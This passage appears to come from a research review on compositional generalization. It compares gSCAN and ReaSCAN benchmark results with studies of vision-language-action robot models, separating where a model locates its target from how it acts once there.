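High scores on gSCAN may also overstate what a network has learned about language. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, pointed out that word order is irrelevant in gSCAN, because a scrambled command still has only one possible meaning. They also found that 62.7% of the test examples for yellow squares and 62.5% of those for red squares require both colour and shape to identify the target. In the other examples, one of the two is enough, for instance when the grid contains only one square.

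This makes split C easier than it looks, but it does not fully explain the 2020 result. An agent that used only colour or only shape would have to guess between at least two objects in 62.5% of the examples, so it would find the target at most about 69% of the time. "World" and "both" found it about 90% of the time.

ReaSCAN, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built in response, uses commands such as "walk to the red circle that is in the same column as a blue square". They chose the other objects in the grid so that misreading part of the command is likely to lead to a wrong target. The Transformer of Qiu and colleagues had nearly mastered red squares on gSCAN, but it scored 58.9% on ReaSCAN's version of that split, according to *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022). The network of Gao and colleagues scored 42.1%.

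Sikarwar and colleagues modified the Transformer, mainly by giving it each cell's row and column directly and by adding layers in which words attend only to words and cells only to cells. The modified model scored 93.1% on red squares and averaged 82.2% over ReaSCAN's seven compositional splits. They did not run the 2020 method on ReaSCAN because Qiu and colleagues' model had already outperformed it on gSCAN.

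### Supplying the true target

Sikarwar and colleagues then ran the most direct test of the 2020 hypothesis. In both training and testing, they added a token to the end of each command that identified which of the 36 cells held the target. The network's average score on ReaSCAN rose from 82.2% to 99.9%. On a split with more deeply nested clauses, its score rose from 27.3% to 99.9%.

They also checked whether the network's errors without the extra token came from failing to locate the target. They froze the trained encoder and fitted a linear layer that predicts the target's cell from its vectors. In 88% of the examples that the full network got wrong, this layer also predicted the wrong cell.

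On gSCAN, the token could add little on B, C and E, because the modified Transformer already scored 99.8% or more without it. The results on D, G and H, where knowing the target made almost no difference, are more informative. The table compares these scores with those of the earlier networks, all as exact match percentages. The network by Kuo, Katz and Barbu combines smaller recurrent networks according to a parse of the command.

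| Split | "World" (2020) | Kuo and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Sikarwar and colleagues | The same, with the true target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Random | 93.94 | 96.73 | 98.60 | 99.95 | 99.9 | – |
| B: Yellow squares | 87.31 | 94.91 | 99.08 | 99.90 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| C: Red squares | 79.77 | 67.72 | 80.31 | 99.25 | 99.9 | 100 |
| D: Novel direction | – | 11.52 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
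| E: Relativity | 52.80 | 76.83 | 87.32 | 99.02 | 99.8 | 100 |
| F: Class inference | – | 98.67 | 99.33 | 99.98 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| G: Adverb, *k* = 1 | – | 1.14 | – | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| H: Adverb to verb | – | 20.98 | 33.60 | 22.16 | 22.9 | 23.4 |

Once a network has the right cell, its ability to act carries over to B, C and E but not to D, G and H, as Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt had expected. The perfect score on E matches that of Hein and Diepold's small network, which had the same information.

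Sikarwar and colleagues object that specialized methods, including the 2020 one, are either hard to adapt to other problems or require extra supervision. Both objections apply to the 2020 method, because its grid size is fixed and it needs location labels. A Transformer does better on gSCAN without either restriction, so there is little practical reason left to use the 2020 method there.

### The splits that knowing the target does not solve

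The failures on D, G and H concern the action sequence. Gao and colleagues found that their network attended to the right cell on D but could not produce the route, as Ruis and colleagues had found with the baseline. Gao and colleagues suggest that the decoder loses track of the agent because it is given only the starting position and does not model how the agent moves. A person would first turn to face the new direction and then walk as usual.

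Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, made substantial progress on split H. Their system generates its own worked examples for each test command. One model produces similar commands by masking some words and filling them in again, and a Transformer predicts the actions for those commands in the same grid. A final network takes up to 16 of these examples and the original command as input. During training, they repeatedly shuffled which symbol stood for which action, so this network had to learn to copy patterns from the examples.

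The system scored 80% on H, compared with 22% for an ordinary Transformer. Spilsbury and colleagues note that only Hein and Diepold's specialized network, which uses additional supervision, had done better. The examples helped mainly by showing how to act. Accuracy fell to 67% without the examples involving the target object, 30% without those containing the adverb, and 21% without those containing the verb.

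The system scored 3% on D and 0% on G. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the training data. Pulling while spinning means four left turns before each pull, and many training sequences have the same form with other actions. The route to the south-west has a rarer pattern, and only 6% of the training data matches it even when symbols can be swapped for one another. The share is 0.0001% for "cautiously". When they fine-tuned an ordinary Transformer on the generated examples, it reached 16% on D but stayed at 0% on G.

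Even with hand-picked examples, some of which may have come from the test set, the system rose only to 50% on D and stayed at 0% on G. Solving these two splits reliably will probably require a different way of producing actions, since neither supplying the true target nor supplying good examples is enough.

### Robots that go to the wrong object

A similar distinction appears in research on vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to a robot's movements. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) includes an experiment that closely resembles a gSCAN split. A simulated arm faced an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, each in its own region of a table, and the instruction named one to grasp. Each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in the other two at test.

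They trained SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, and tested it in 100 episodes of each kind.

| Outcome | Familiar pairs of object and region | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |

The arm kept some of its ability to grasp but almost never went to the right object. Choosing at random among the five objects would reach the right one about 20% of the time, so SmolVLA's rate of 2% suggests that it went to places where the named object had stood in training. On gSCAN, the model trained with the older auxiliary loss also located red squares less often than chance.

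### Guiding the arm to the right object

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, wrote the distinction as an equation. For one stage of a task, such as grasping, let *B* be the event that the arm enters the area around the right object, and *S* the event that the stage succeeds. Then

P(S) = P(B) · P(S | B)

They call the two factors binding and competence. Unlike the equation for gSCAN, this one has no sum over possible targets, because a stage cannot succeed unless the arm reaches the right object.

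They tested π0.5, a widely used model, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. It succeeded in 94.0% of trials on ten tasks from its training set, but in 39.0% on sixteen tasks that changed one element, such as the object, destination or scene.

To find out how much of this loss came from binding, they moved the gripper to a suitable position beside the right object and let the unchanged model continue. On eight of the altered tasks, the grasp success rate rose from 64.5% to 95.8%. This intervention is similar to that of Sikarwar and colleagues, who supplied the true cell.

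Their full system, ReGuide, also monitors where the arm is heading and intervenes when it approaches the wrong object. It raised success on the altered tasks from 39.0% to 94.5% when the simulator supplied the true object positions, and to 87.5% when the system located the objects itself. On a real arm, success on new combinations and unfamiliar objects rose from 15.0% to 90.0%.

Choosing the right target accounts for only part of this gain. ReGuide also sets the gripper's angle, limits some later movements and completes some placements. A simpler version that only moved the gripper to a fixed height above the right object or destination reached 68.5%. The model's own skill also matters. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced its actions after the first intervention with a fixed routine of lowering and closing the gripper, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%.

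### Locating the target without going there

In the 2020 ablation, "world" often located red squares without acting on their location. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in π0.5 and identified part of its cause.

They swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models they tested closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 121 of 200 and reached the moved object in 42. Yet π0.5's attention followed the object. Attention from the words naming the object to the image area containing it was 6.4 times the average, compared with at most 1.5 times in the four other models they measured.

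In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The image vectors can take in information from the instruction and pass it to the part that generates actions, or that part can attend to the instruction directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn. For this test they excluded cases where the object was in a place familiar from other tasks, which reduced the original count to 29 of 200.

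| Blocked route | Moved object reached, of 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

The model does use what it has located, since it never reached the moved object when they blocked the route through the image. But the direct route tends to send the arm to the object's old position. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes when they blocked the direct route.

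They then adjusted the two effects while the model was running. If *v* is the movement that π0.5 predicts, *v*ᵢ its prediction when the image vectors cannot use the object's name, and *v*ₐ its prediction with the direct route blocked, the new movement is

v′ = v + 5(v − vᵢ) − (v − vₐ)

The formula amplifies the first difference, which is the effect of locating the object, and removes the second, which is the direct effect of the instruction. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the rate of reaching the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the model's attention barely distinguished from other objects.

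Like the weighting in the 2020 network, this correction strengthens the influence of a location that the model has already found, but it may be needed for a different reason. Robot demonstrations often put an object in the same place, so a model can learn to associate the object's name with that place. gSCAN varies the positions of its objects, so a model can't learn where to go from the command alone. When Qiu and colleagues trained their Transformer without attention from the decoder to the words, its scores on B, C and E fell slightly, to about 96%. The scores should have risen if a direct route from the words had been overriding the target's location. Nobody has run the corresponding test on "world", so it remains unclear whether its decoder failed to use the location or had learned something that competed with it.

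### Predicting the target as part of acting

Some robot models now also predict the target. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that predicts an encoded picture of the target object, a map of the places to touch, and the object's three-dimensional shape and position. The part that generates movements receives these predictions. As in the 2020 method, the model makes the predictions before it generates actions, and training includes separate losses for them.

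Yu and colleagues report that their model improves on π0, the model they started from, by 1.5% on LIBERO and 38.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a version that tests robustness. These gains do not isolate the effect of predicting the target, because the new model also trained on 8.8 million additional examples about objects and how to handle them. The part that generates movements still receives features of the image and the instruction directly, so the arm may not follow an accurate prediction, just as the 2020 decoder might not.

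### Limits of the comparison

A gSCAN network receives a description of every cell, while a robot has to recognize objects in camera images. A robot that fails to find the target may therefore have misunderstood the instruction or failed to recognize the object. Robots also receive new images as they move, whereas the 2020 network plans the whole route from the initial grid.

The ability to act is also less stable in robots. When Emukpere and colleagues placed objects at random over the whole table, SmolVLA grasped any object in only 12% of episodes, compared with 98% when objects stayed near fixed places. It succeeded in 15% of episodes with one object on the table, up from 2% with two. They take this increase as evidence that choosing the target is the main difficulty, but the arm still failed in 85% of episodes when there was only one object to choose, so much of the problem must lie in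 seeing the object or moving to it. In a less random setting, π0.5 ended near the right object in 60% of episodes and grasped it in 10%.

There is also no evidence that the 2020 paper influenced this research. Emukpere and colleagues do not cite it, and neither do Zhang, Liu and colleagues or Zhang, Li and colleagues. The later gSCAN papers do cite it, but Gao, Qiu, Sikarwar and their colleagues treat it as a competing method, and Spilsbury and colleagues mention it in a survey of earlier approaches. None of these four papers adopted its target predictor.
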